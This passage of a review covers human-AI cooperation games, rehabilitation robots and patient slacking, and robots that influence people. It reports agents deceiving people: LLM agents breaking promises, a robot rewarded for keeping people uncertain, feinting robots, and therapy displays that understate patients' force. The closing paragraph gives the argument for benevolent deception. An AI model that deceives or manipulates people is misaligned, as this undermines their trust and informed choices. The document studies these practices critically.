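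The fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. Human experts who examined the agents' written reasoning found that most of these breaches were attempts to avoid risk or an unequal result. Of the three personas, people cooperated most with the one that occasionally broke promises. This doesn't show that the broken promises helped, because the personas also differed in other ways, and Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. An agent that made no promise and declined to cooperate with a likely defector might have done just as well without misleading anyone.

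Constant generosity rewards defection, most clearly when the same partners keep playing. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 30 points, mutual defection gives each 17, and a lone defector gets 37 while the cooperator gets nothing. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner that always cooperates, a player can expect 185 points (5 × 37) from defecting throughout and 150 (5 × 30) from cooperating. Each additional round adds 7 points to the gain from defecting.

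Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, reverses this incentive. Constant defection now earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later one, for an average total of 105, while cooperation still earns 150.

The language model in this experiment, GPT-5.2, played much like tit-for-tat. It nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. The 234 participants knew when they were playing an AI. They cooperated with it in 49 per cent of rounds without chat, 84 per cent when they could chat once before each game, and 85 per cent when they could chat before every round. People who chatted every round with a human partner cooperated about 8 percentage points less often than those who chatted with the AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

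Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty when people could talk. They did not test pairs of people who couldn't talk, so the experiment cannot show whether conversation removed a penalty or there was none to begin with. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 with each other, partly to allow for the AI's slower replies.

SRPO, Qu and colleagues' training method against free-riding, may give an agent's human partner a reason to free-ride. At very high risk aversion, it makes an agent in the work-or-rest game work about 95 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a person who noticed this would expect a payoff of 0.95 from resting and 0.6 from working. Not everyone would rest, since a third of the second players in the Trust game were fair to the AI even though it cost them money.

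### Rewards, punishments and visible contributions

Other players can also impose the consequences that a generous agent does not. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, tested this with nearly 2,000 people, who played 20 rounds of a public-goods game in groups of four, with the usual multiplier of 1.6. All the players were human, but the experimenters told some of them that the other three were machines, so any difference in behavior came from what people believed about their partners. The table shows how many more tokens people contributed per round when they thought their partners were human.

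| What players could see or do | Difference in tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See the group total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and pay to reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and pay to punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone or punishments alone raised contributions to supposed machines but did not close the gap. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as though testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible. Players used only about 4 per cent of opportunities to punish supposed machines, so the threat of punishment probably mattered more than the punishments themselves.

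Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data and present it as exploratory. Some of the narrowing may have come from the groups who thought everyone was human. Their contributions were about one token lower with both tools than with either alone, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The gap also depended on how many machines people thought they were playing with. In the simplest version of the game, people who believed that only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as those who believed that all were human. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found something similar with real programs. The study put 236 people into groups of three, each with a scripted bot labelled as either a human or an AI. The bot contributed all of its 100 tokens, matched the group's previous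 average or contributed nothing. People saw only the group's total.

The label changed people's contributions by less than 5 tokens, and the bot's strategy had no significant effect on them either, even though a bot that gave everything added 37.5 tokens a round to each person's payoff compared with a bot that gave nothing. People responded to the group's total but could not tell which member was responsible for it, so a free-riding machine could go unnoticed in such a group, and a generous one would get no credit. In Clean Up, where players could see who had been cleaning, people did more of the shared work.

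### Performance against acceptance

People may not want an agent as a partner even if it works hard. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which a person and an agent catch moving targets worth different numbers of points to maximize the team's score. Five agents used the same planning program with different rules. Each person tried the agents in pairs and chose the one they preferred from each pair, once with up to 5 targets on the screen and once with up to 15. The last two columns show the percentage of the time people chose each agent.

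| Agent | Rule | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Pursues the best targets regardless of the person | 20 | 23 |
| Omit | Leaves targets that the person is heading for | 65 | 62 |
| Divide | Like Omit, but keeps to the half of the screen away from the person | 49 | 68 |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before choosing a new target | 50 | 54 |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but prefers low-value targets | 67 | 44 |

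The Ignorant agent scored the most points, and people scored the fewest when they played with it. Neither player's score explained people's choices well. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also disliked agents that took targets they were already chasing.

Leaving the person's current target alone made the agent about three times as popular and lowered the team's score little, if at all. With up to 15 targets, teams with Omit scored slightly higher than teams with Ignorant, though not reliably. With up to 5, teams with Ignorant scored highest and teams with Omit were close behind.

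People received a flat $5, so they lost no money by preferring a weaker partner. They might have tolerated the Ignorant agent more if their pay had depended on the team's score. People liked Bottom-Feeder when targets were scarce, presumably because it left them the most valuable targets and catching those was the enjoyable part of the game. They might resent a robot that left them unpleasant work, such as carrying the heavy end of a table, so acceptance may be an unreliable way to detect free-riding.

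### What this implies for an agent's strategy

Together, these experiments favour an agent that starts by cooperating, stops when its partner exploits it and resumes when the partner cooperates again. The agent should say what it plans to do, because conversation raised cooperation in both the Block Dilemma and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It should also follow that plan, since none of the results show that misleading people makes them cooperate more.

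The reward used in Coins would not reliably produce such an agent. It gives weight to the partner's points however the partner behaves, and in self-play the agent meets only partners that are equally considerate. A designer could add partners that exploit kindness so that the agent learns when to withdraw it, just as adding idle partners can teach an agent to work.

In one-off encounters, the agent has no later round in which to respond, so consequences have to come from elsewhere, such as a record that future partners can see or a rule that lets others reward and punish. Groups need a way to identify who contributed what, or even a well-chosen strategy will have little effect on anyone.

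A robot using a conditional strategy must also judge its partner accurately. In a physical task, a person may push weakly because they are tired, confused or less able, and a robot that treated this as defection would punish them for something they could not help. If both partners copied each other's last move, a single slip could start a long series of retaliations. GPT-5.2 punished defection for longer than people did. A robot therefore needs to compare a person's effort with their ability before it withdraws help, and it should forgive an isolated lapse. This matters most with patients, who may reduce their effort without meaning to take advantage of the robot.

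## Rehabilitation robots and patients who reduce their effort

After a stroke, some patients practise moving a weakened arm or leg with a robot that can finish the movement for them. Patients need to make an effort to benefit fully, but a robot that pushes well leaves them little reason to make one. Here the patient is the free-rider, usually unintentionally. A good robot leaves the patient as much of the work as they can manage.

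### How effort fades when errors stay small

Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort or force when the error in a movement is small. It follows from the way people adjust their movements in general. According to *Computational neurorehabilitation*, a review of models of recovery, people who encounter unfamiliar forces adapt in a way that reduces both their error and their effort. In symbols, they minimize something like

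V = ½e² + ½wu²

where e is the remaining error, u is the effort, and w is the weight that effort carries relative to error.

Suppose that a unit of effort removes a unit of error, and that after each movement a person changes their effort slightly in whichever direction lowers V. A little more effort lowers the error term at a rate of e and raises the effort term at a rate of wu. The next effort is therefore u + α(e − wu), where α sets the size of the adjustment. Writing γ for αw gives

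u_new = αe + (1 − γ)u

An error on one movement adds to the effort on the next, while existing effort decays by a fixed fraction each time. If a robot prevents all error, only the decay remains. With α and γ both at 0.1, a person's effort falls from 0.50 to 0.24 after seven movements, even though the person has not decided to do less.

*Generalization in Adaptation to Stable and Unstable Dynamics* derives a similar rule for muscle activation. *Physically interacting humans regulate muscle coactivation to improve visuo-haptic perception* gives the rule in this form for the tensing of opposing muscles, but finds that it mispredicts how people tense them while connected to a partner. *Computational neurorehabilitation* points out that people sometimes repeat a familiar movement even after experiencing one that takes much less effort. The rule is therefore only an approximation, and some patients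 will slack less than it predicts.

### Does slacking slow recovery?

There is little clinical evidence that slacking is harmful, though engineers widely treat it as such. Balasubramanian (2026), in *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, cites an analysis in which Casadio and Sanguineti fitted a model to data from a robot therapy study. Patients with a higher fitted value for slacking improved less on the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, a standard clinical test of impairment after stroke.

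The fuller account of the model in *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* weakens the case. The data came from nine people with long-standing strokes who trained for ten sessions, and only the few least impaired slacked significantly. The best predictor of the long-term outcome was a different measure, how much a patient retained from one movement to the next. Severely impaired patients also recovered more when they performed better. Since a robot's help improves performance, these patients may benefit from help that would make a less impaired patient slack.

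Reinkensmeyer, who has developed such robots for 35 years, knows of only two clinical trials, both published in 2009, in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the therapy it was compared with. One tested an early version of the Lokomat, a machine that moves a person's legs on a treadmill. This version had no active safeguard against slacking. In the other trial, a device moved the wrists of passive patients in the control group, while the other group used a robot that responded to their muscle signals. This trial is therefore better evidence for active practice than against robots.

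Neither trial proves that slacking caused the poorer result, because a robot and a therapist differ in other ways besides how much effort they get from a patient. Robot therapy for the arm helps a little on average. Balasubramanian cites a meta-analysis of 90 randomized trials, with about 2,500 people, that found an improvement of about 2 points on the Fugl-Meyer scale.

### When more help is useful

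Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026) pooled nine randomized trials with 272 stroke survivors in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*. To isolate the effect of physical help, they chose trials in which both groups trained in similar ways with the same robot and differed mainly in the help they received. The groups given the assistance being tested improved by 0.43 standard deviations more than the others, but the 95 per cent interval, from −0.007 to 0.858, just included zero. In trials restricted to people with long-standing strokes, the difference was 0.53, with an interval from 0.067 to 0.992. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

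We can learn little about slacking from this result, because Choudhuri and colleagues excluded trials in which one group had to make more effort than the other. Some of the trials they included compared help with no help, while one compared constant guidance with help that adapted to the patient. A positive average is therefore not evidence that more force is always better.

Physical help can also motivate people. Farrens, Reinsdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Variants of active assist robotic therapy*, studied 46 people who played video games with a finger robot more than six months after a stroke. The robot helped one group move their fingers. For another group, the software made the game easier instead, for example by enlarging the paddle or slowing the ball. Both groups succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts, but those without physical help reported lower motivation because they felt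 less competent. Participants answered the motivation questionnaire after a single session, so the study does not show whether the difference lasts.

Balasubramanian expects this benefit to reverse when help makes an exercise so easy that it is boring. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the idea that the right amount of help depends on the patient. *Impact of the robotic-assistance level on upper extremity function in stroke patients* recommends more help for patients with severe impairment and less for those with mild impairment, based on a sub-analysis of an earlier trial. This is weaker evidence than a trial designed to compare levels of help.

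*A comparison of the effects and usability of two exoskeletal robots* found no difference in impairment between patients who trained with a powered arm device and those who trained with an unpowered one. The unpowered group did better on measures of function and social participation. The patients still had moderate strength in the upper arm, so the result may not apply to people who can barely move.

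### Assist-as-needed and its loophole

Most designers respond to slacking with assist-as-needed control, in which the robot gives only the help required to complete the movement. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* contrasts this with controllers that keep the limb on a fixed path. An assist-as-needed robot does not intervene while the patient can move independently, but helps when performance falls below an acceptable level. Many such robots adjust their help from one trial to the next, according to *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons*.

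The finger robot of Farrens and colleagues used a simple rule. It increased its help by one step after each miss and reduced it by a quarter of a step after each success. If a patient succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, the average change is

(1 − p) − p/4

steps per attempt. This is zero when p = 0.8, so the help stops changing, on average, once the patient succeeds four times in five.

The rule has a loophole because the robot cannot distinguish a miss caused by weakness from one caused by lack of effort. A patient who pushes less misses more often, so the robot helps more. Farrens and colleagues closed this loophole by adjusting the help in the first session of the week and then keeping it fixed. Their robot also waited for the patient to start each movement with a force of at least 2 newtons. The patient therefore could not be completely passive, but could still start the movement and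 let the robot finish it.

If a robot has to keep increasing its help, the patient may be slacking. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* checked for this in two patients. After an initial settling period, the robot's help did not increase within or across five trials, which suggests that both patients stayed active. Two patients over five trials are too few to show that the method prevents slacking in general.

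### Therapy as a two-player game

The patient's trade-off between error and effort has the same form as the scores in the table-pushing game from the opening section. If the robot's objective also penalizes its own effort, therapy becomes a game in which each side's effort depends on how much the other contributes.

Consider a simplified example, invented here for illustration rather than taken from any study. A patient and a robot together move a hand towards a target one unit away. As with the two robots that pushed an object in the opening section, their efforts add up, with h for the patient's and r for the robot's. Each side minimizes its own version of V, with an effort weight of 1 for the patient and w for the robot. At the Nash equilibrium,

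h = e and r = e/w, so e = 1/(2 + 1/w)

where e is the remaining error. The table shows the result for several robots.

| Robot's effort weight | Patient's effort | Robot's effort | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| No robot | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Raising the robot's weight from 0.1 to 10 makes the patient work almost six times as hard. The patient gets more practice, but the hand covers only 52 per cent of the distance instead of 92 per cent. The patient's score gets worse because both error and effort increase. Neither player's score includes the later benefit of practice for recovery. A patient who responds only to the present movement will therefore prefer the robot that helps more, even if the one that helps less would do them more good.

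Under the slacking rule, effort stops changing when αe = γu, or u = e/w, where w is now the patient's own weight. This is the patient's best reply in the game, so a patient can reach the same equilibrium by gradual, automatic adjustment, without thinking about the robot.

In this example the patient works hardest with no robot, so the case for providing one depends on what the game leaves out, such as motivation and the experience of completing a movement. The case for a robot is strongest for people who can do little alone. Suppose the patient's weight is 10 instead of 1. Alone, this patient covers 9 per cent of the distance, and a robot with a weight of 10 raises that only to 17 per cent. A robot with a weight of 0.1 raises it to 91 per cent, but the patient's effort falls from 0.09 to 0.01. No fixed weight gives this patient both a nearly complete movement and a good share of the work.

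### The Genoa artificial partner

Researchers at the University of Genoa have built a robot controller around this game. Parodi, Viola and colleagues, in *Rehabilitation as a game* (2024), describe slacking as the patient's optimal behaviour during the interaction, and argue that a robot has to be "lazier" than the patient to reduce it. Their robot minimizes

J = ½ω_p|x_T − x(T)|² + ½ω_v|v(T)|² + ½ρ Σ|u_R(t)|²

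The first term penalizes the distance between the hand's final position x(T) and the target x_T. The second penalizes the hand's final speed v(T), and the third penalizes the robot's effort u_R, summed over the movement. The constants ω_p and ω_v weight the first two terms, and ρ weights the robot's effort. The researchers assume that the patient has a cost function of the same form.

The robot has to estimate how hard the patient is pushing, but it measures only the position and velocity of the hand. It therefore models itself and the patient's arm as one rigid body with a known mass and resistance, which moves according to the sum of the patient's force and the robot's. The robot subtracts its own force, which is known, and attributes the rest to the patient. Because its sensors are noisy, it combines their readings with a prior assumption that the patient's force changes smoothly and tends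 to fade towards zero.

The controller uses this estimate on the next trial, and the researchers expect the pair to approach a Nash equilibrium over repeated trials. In an earlier test of this kind of partner, *Artificial Partners to Understand Joint Action*, De Vicariis, Pusceddu and colleagues (2022) found that people and the robot developed coordination much like that of two people and consistent with Nash equilibria.

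Estimating the patient's force could help close the loophole in assist-as-needed control, because the robot could then distinguish accurate movements made by the patient from those it produced itself. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on the model used to calculate it. Involuntary muscle stiffness is common after a stroke, and the robot would count the resulting force as the patient's action.

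Parodi and colleagues propose starting with a "generous" robot (ρ = 0.1) and moving gradually towards a "lazy" one (ρ = 10) as the patient improves. Their 2024 test compared only these two fixed settings, with one healthy participant who reached for six targets 10 cm away. The generous robot pushed harder than the lazy one, and the participant's hand moved in nearly straight lines rather than more curved and irregular paths. The researchers reported the robot's forces but not whether the participant worked harder, and they did not measure recovery, so the effect on patients is still unknown.

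The lazy robot has a high effort weight and behaves accordingly, so a patient who concludes that it will give little help is right. It does not pretend to be weak, unlike the simulated robot that pulled a table backwards to seem reluctant.

### Reactive partners and fixed guidance

Studying how healthy people learn can show whether good performance with help lasts once the help is gone, which a single session of robot therapy cannot. In *Interaction with a reactive partner improves learning in contrast to passive guidance*, Ivanova, Eden and colleagues (2022) trained 180 people to follow a moving target by bending and straightening the wrist. Some practised alone. For the others, a soft, medium or rigid virtual spring connected the wrist to one of several partners.

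Trajectory guidance pulled the wrist along the target's known path. The other partners were a second person or a robot that imitated how people interact, and neither knew the path in advance. This reactive robot predicted where the target would go and responded to the person's movement. One version was more accurate than the person had been at the start, and the other was less accurate. Everyone trained for 20 trials, then was tested without a partner immediately, a day later and a week later. The tests included the practised path and a new one.

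Trajectory guidance with a rigid spring produced almost perfect tracking from the first trial, but it left people with the weakest skills. On the practised path, they made larger errors than people who had trained with a human partner. A week later, they also made larger errors on the new path than people who had trained with a human or with either version of the reactive robot. They even did worse than people who had practised alone.

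The reactive robot avoided this harm, but only training with another person gave a clear advantage over practising alone. The main lesson for robot design is that people can make smaller errors during training and still learn less. People under guidance may have learned less because they made less effort, or because the robot removed the errors they needed to learn from. The study measured how people learn a new skill, and recovery from a stroke may not follow the same pattern.

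### When patient and robot learn together

The robots described so far follow controllers or adjustment rules that engineers wrote. In principle, a robot could instead use reinforcement learning to work out when each patient needs help. An, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this with an ankle robot in *Human-Machine Co-Adaptation for Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation*. The robot moves a foot pedal along a set path, and the person presses on it with the toes or heel, following a number on a screen.

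Two agents learned together in simulation. One chose the numbers on the screen, and the other switched the motor between two controllers. A simulated patient, modelled on one of the volunteers, responded to the numbers with some random variation. Both agents received the same reward, which combined accuracy, smoothness and effort. One version gave extra weight to effort, and the other to smoothness, which encouraged the robot to take over.

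After this training, 13 healthy people tried the robot. For the volunteer on whom the simulated patient was based, the effort-weighted reward raised the size of the person's action from 419 to 502, or by 20 per cent, with the same set of controllers, but it also raised the tracking error from 2.3 to 309. Another set of controllers gave a much better compromise under the effort-weighted reward, with an action of 468 and an error of 4.6, so the choice of controllers mattered at least as much as the reward. Another volunteer could not complete the exercise with the first set.

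The effort part of the reward measures how much the agent varies its instructions, not how hard the person pushes, so an agent could earn it by often changing the number on the screen while the person ignored it. If someone follows the instructions poorly or does too little, the system also stops prompting them for more effort and moves towards passive exercise. This protects patients who cannot do more, but the help also encourages slacking.

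*Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) models this joint learning as two agents, the patient and the robot, who take turns improving their policies. The pair settles at a Nash equilibrium if each can choose its best action without knowing the part of the situation that only the other controls. When both change at once, they are more likely to cycle between policies. The researchers tested these results only in numerical experiments. Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee good therapy, because the robot may do everything and the patient nothing at that equilibrium.

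#### Why task success is the wrong reward

The first row of the table for the game above shows this equilibrium. When the robot's effort weight is zero, its only objective is to reach the target, so it covers the whole distance and leaves the patient nothing to do. A learning algorithm rewarded only for task success would tend towards the same result, with excellent training scores.

Adding a bonus for the patient's effort seems the obvious remedy, but in the simplified game it works only if the robot accounts for how the patient will respond. A robot that treats the patient's effort as fixed has no reason to change its own behaviour. Suppose instead that the robot anticipates the patient's reply, has no effort weight of its own and receives a bonus of b for each unit of patient effort. Its best push is then

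r = 1 − 2b

and both the patient's effort and the remaining error equal b. With b = 0.25, the robot covers half the distance, the patient covers a quarter, and a quarter is left. With b above 0.5, the best push is negative, so the robot pushes against the patient to make them work harder. A bonus that is too large can therefore turn an assistant into an opponent.

Timing also matters, because patients reduce their effort gradually. Suppose the robot with b = 0.25 raises its push from 0.50 to 0.75. On the next movement the patient still contributes 0.25, so the error disappears and the robot's reward doubles from about 0.03 to 0.06. Over the following movements the patient's effort falls to 0.125, and the reward drops to about 0.02, lower than before the change. A robot that learns only from the immediate result of each push will learn to help too much, even if its reward includes a bonus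 for the patient's effort.

### Designing the robot's help

The studies above support parts of the following approach, but none tested it as a whole on patients.

A designer should reward the robot for the patient's measured force towards the target, relative to what that patient can produce, and should not count instructions to push as effort. The designer should also reward task success, but only up to a chosen level, such as 80 per cent. Without that limit, the robot can keep gaining reward by replacing the patient's work with its own. The effort reward needs a limit too, so that the robot does not start to push against the patient. When the learning algorithm compares levels of help, it should try each one for enough movements for the patient's effort to adapt.

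The robot should record how much it and the patient each contribute, as well as the accuracy of the movement. Balasubramanian suggests dividing the size of the robot's force by the size of the combined force. The result is 0 when the patient does everything and 1 when the robot does. It can exceed 1 if the patient pushes against the robot, which might indicate resistance or stiff muscles. In the simplified game, this measure is 0.91 for the generous robot and 0.09 for the lazy one.

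A robot's help may decrease because the patient is improving. Duret, Courtial and colleagues (2015), in *Use of a Robotic Device for the Rehabilitation of Severe Upper Limb*, followed 25 people with severe arm weakness through 16 sessions with a robot, and found that its guidance had decreased by the twelfth. But robots can also reduce their help on a schedule, so the patient should regularly perform a few movements without help. Farrens and colleagues included such a test at the start of the third session. Repeating the test after several days, as in the experiment by Ivanova and colleagues, would show whether the patient has kept the improvement.

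The robot should withdraw help in small steps, separately for different movements, when the patient reaches the target success rate and their unassisted movements show that they could do more. In one of their games, Farrens and colleagues set the help separately for each finger and direction, so a patient who struggled to straighten a finger did not automatically get more help with bending it. A severely impaired patient may need substantial help for a long time, and the robot should not treat that as slacking.

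A drop in effort needs more careful interpretation, because slacking, fatigue and pain can all make a patient push less. One way to tell them apart is to ask the patient for a brief maximum push at the start of the session and again when effort drops.

| What the robot observes | Likely cause | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort, but the maximum push is unchanged | Slacking | Reduce help slightly and watch the success rate |
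| Less effort, and the maximum push has fallen | Fatigue | Offer a rest, then restore help |
| The patient reports pain, whatever the forces show | Pain | Stop, and resume with more help or a smaller movement only if the therapist agrees |
| Little force in every test since the first session | Weakness | Keep enough help for the patient to complete some movements |

The maximum-push test is imperfect because it depends on the patient's willingness to try. A therapist may notice what it misses. In *Robot-mediated physical Human-Human Interaction in Neurorehabilitation*, Vianello, Short and colleagues (2025) propose connecting therapist and patient through robots, so that the therapist can feel how the patient moves and increase the help, reduce it or add resistance. Even when a robot works alone, the patient should be able to ask for help or stop at any time without the robot counting either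 request as a lack of effort. Someone in pain may also push weakly during the test, so the robot should ask about pain first.

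## Keeping people engaged over many sessions, with and without deception

Rehabilitation can take weeks, so a robot that keeps a patient working by hiding its ability or goal would have to mislead the same person repeatedly. The volunteers in the pole-balancing experiment had only five trials with the misleading robot, which is too few to show whether the effect would last. Even if it did, a designer would still need to know whether people would accept the deception and whether an honest robot could get the same effort from them.

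### Why influence fades

In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), Sagheb, Mun and colleagues tested how long a robot can keep changing people's behaviour. They define influence as actions that are part of the robot's best plan and cause nearby people to change what they do. A robot can therefore influence someone without giving them a false belief.

In their first experiment, a simulated car was programmed to slow human drivers down. It computed its moves from a model of the driver, treating each encounter as a separate game in which the car moved first and the driver made the best reply. For example, the model might predict that a driver on a highway would brake if the car pulled in front. Drivers earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Each met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout.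 Forty-five people took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got.

The online participants passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. The ten drivers got significantly further in all three settings. They had practised without the robot until they reached expert scores, so better driving skill probably explains little of the change. In the car's model, people always responded to the same move in the same way, but in practice they learned to anticipate the car and either ignored it or drove around it.

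The plate-carrying robot that feigned weakness relied on a similar assumption, because the person in its model never learns that the robot is pretending.

### Keeping people uncertain

Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways to make the robot harder to anticipate. One added random variation to its movements, and another rewarded it for taking paths unlike its earlier ones. The third rewarded it for keeping the person unsure whether it cared about avoiding a collision:

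total reward = task reward + λH(b)

Here b is the person's belief about whether the robot wants to avoid collisions, H is the entropy of that belief, a measure of their uncertainty, and λ sets how much reward the robot gets for that uncertainty. H is 1 bit when the person thinks both possibilities are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when they are 90 per cent sure of one. Because the robot did lose reward for collisions, the bonus gave it a reason to make an accurate belief less accurate. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot may mislead people, although it aims to create doubt rather than any particular false belief.

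In simulations with five kinds of artificial driver, the third method slowed every kind more than the original car or the randomly varying one did. The researchers then tried it on a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone flew across their path, 25 times with each of two controllers. The original controller always made the drone back away when a person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable controller switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance, and with it the drone spent significantly less time backing away.

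The researchers take this as a sign that people gave way more often. But the measure also depends on the drone's rule, because a drone that waits until someone is very close will back away less no matter what that person believes. The original drone backed away more in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that unpredictability prevented a decline.

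Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, report the same drone data but model the person differently. Their robot estimates both the person's current strategy, such as aggressive or defensive driving, and how the person changes strategy in response to the robot. It updates both estimates as it observes the person's behavior, and it accounts for later encounters when planning. It can then avoid a move that would slow a driver now but make them more aggressive next time.

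Twenty people drove alongside this car, the original car and a randomly varying one. They met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The new car slowed people significantly more than the other two in both settings. People still found ways around the randomly varying car, so random variation alone did not preserve its influence. At the intersection, the new car also had fewer collisions than the others.

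People rated the new car as harder to predict and said they had to change their driving more. The car also succeeded by reducing the progress that earned them points. The questionnaire had no questions about whether they trusted the car or would drive with it again. "Long-term" here means dozens of short encounters rather than weeks. A patient whose arm is strapped to a robot has more reason than these drivers to want it to be predictable.

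### A game in which feints are welcome

People may enjoy a robot that misleads them if misleading moves are part of the game. In *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, de Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues had 78 people play against a wheeled robot in an arena four metres square with a tower in each corner. The robot tried to knock down a tower. The player tried to capture all four by holding down a button on each for a total of ten seconds, and could protect a tower by standing in the robot's way.

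The researchers wrote the robot's strategy by hand. When its interests and the player's clashed strongly enough, the robot picked the two most promising towers for itself. It headed for the one the player would most want to defend, then turned towards the other. In one version it turned late without changing speed, and in another it turned sharply and accelerated. A third version never feinted. Each version had 26 players, who did not know that the robot might deceive them, although some may have watched earlier games.

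Players in both versions where the robot feinted noticed the feints and reported significantly more fun than players whose robot never feinted. The association between version and fun was modest, at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.06 to 0.44. Players in the version without feints also tended to say they would have enjoyed feints.

The feinting robots were also harder to beat. Most players beat the robot that never feinted, about half beat the feinting robot that turned at a steady speed, and most lost to the feinting robot that accelerated. The extra fun may have come from facing a harder opponent. An even contest cannot fully explain it, because players enjoyed the two feinting versions about equally despite their different win rates. A faster robot that never feinted would have been a useful comparison. Each person played only one game of about 90 seconds,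 so the study does not show whether feints stay entertaining.

de Oliveira and colleagues argue that nobody will blame the robot for a feint, because players expect feints in sports from soccer to boxing. They contrast this with a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors. An earlier experiment had found that its cheating made people more engaged, but they think a robot that breaks the rules would be as unwelcome as a person who does.

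Most of the reasons a feint is acceptable do not apply to a therapist's false signal. The player knows that the robot is an opponent, while the patient relies on the therapist as an ally. A feint misleads the player about where the robot is heading for only a few seconds, until the robot's next turn. If a therapy robot understates a patient's strength, the patient may never discover that they were misled about their own body, and may act on the false belief at home.

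### Displays that make patients push harder

Therapy robots have already used false signals of this kind. In the 2000s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a robot for hand exercises whose screen understated what the patient had done. *Feedback Distortion for Rehabilitation* explains that people tend to repeat their previous performance, so if the screen shows less than last time, they work harder until it shows the same level again. Suppose a push of 2 newtons normally fills a bar on the screen. If the software shows only 80 per cent of the true force, the patient must push with 2.5 newtons to fill it.

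The researchers wanted the distortion to go unnoticed, because patients might otherwise dismiss the screen as unreliable. They first measured the smallest change in force that people could reliably detect, then increased the distortion gradually. The table combines figures from the Institute, *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion* (Brewer, Fagan and colleagues, 2005) and *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2004).

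| Participants | Smallest noticeable change in force | Increase in force with a distorted display |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 19.7% | 30.0% |
| Aged 61 to 81 | 31.0% | 72.5% |
| One person with impaired movement | 46.0% | 97.7% |

These large effects come from experimental sessions rather than a course of treatment, and there is much less evidence on recovery. Brewer (2006), in *Visual Feedback Manipulation for Hand Rehabilitation in a Robotic Environment*, tried the method with three people who had long-standing effects of stroke or brain injury. All three exceeded the performance predicted by their assessment at the start of each session, and all improved in function. With only three patients, the improvement could have come from the practice rather than the distortion.

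Exaggerating a person's mistakes has had less success. In *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation*, Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky (2007) taught 51 able-bodied people a pinching movement and made the errors of one finger or both look 20 per cent larger. In some conditions this changed which finger improved more, but people did not learn the whole movement any faster.

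### Does the distortion have to be secret?

Kim and Mugisha (2014), in *Effect of explicit visual feedback distortion on human gait*, come closest to answering this. Nine healthy people walked on a treadmill while two bars on a screen showed the lengths of their left and right steps. The software made the right bar up to 16 per cent too tall. The researchers told the walkers about the distortion and asked them not to be misled by it and to keep their natural, even steps.

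The walkers still compensated for the false bar. At the highest distortion, their left steps were on average 4.3 per cent longer than their right steps, and they said they had not noticed any change. In an earlier experiment, 12 people had walked with a distorted display without knowing it was distorted. Their steps became slightly more uneven than those of the informed group, though the difference was significant only at a distortion of 8 per cent.

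Disclosure therefore weakened the effect but didn't remove it, even though the informed walkers were trying to resist. A patient who had agreed to the exercise would have no reason to resist. But the two experiments followed different procedures, and they measured the evenness of steps rather than effort. We also don't know whether the effect would last over many sessions. The walkers' response may fade more slowly than the drivers' did, because the walkers adjusted without noticing, while the drivers who learned to get around the influential car did so deliberately.

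### Praise for wrong answers

The Carnegie Mellon display made people think they had done worse than they had, but a robot can also encourage people by overstating how well they did. Shim and Arkin argue in *Other-oriented Robot Deception* that social robots should deceive people only for the benefit of the person deceived. They point to doctors who give placebos, and to a German nursing home with a fake bus stop outside, where residents with Alzheimer's disease who wander off can wait safely. They also cite the Pygmalion effect, in which pupils do better when their teachers expect more of them.

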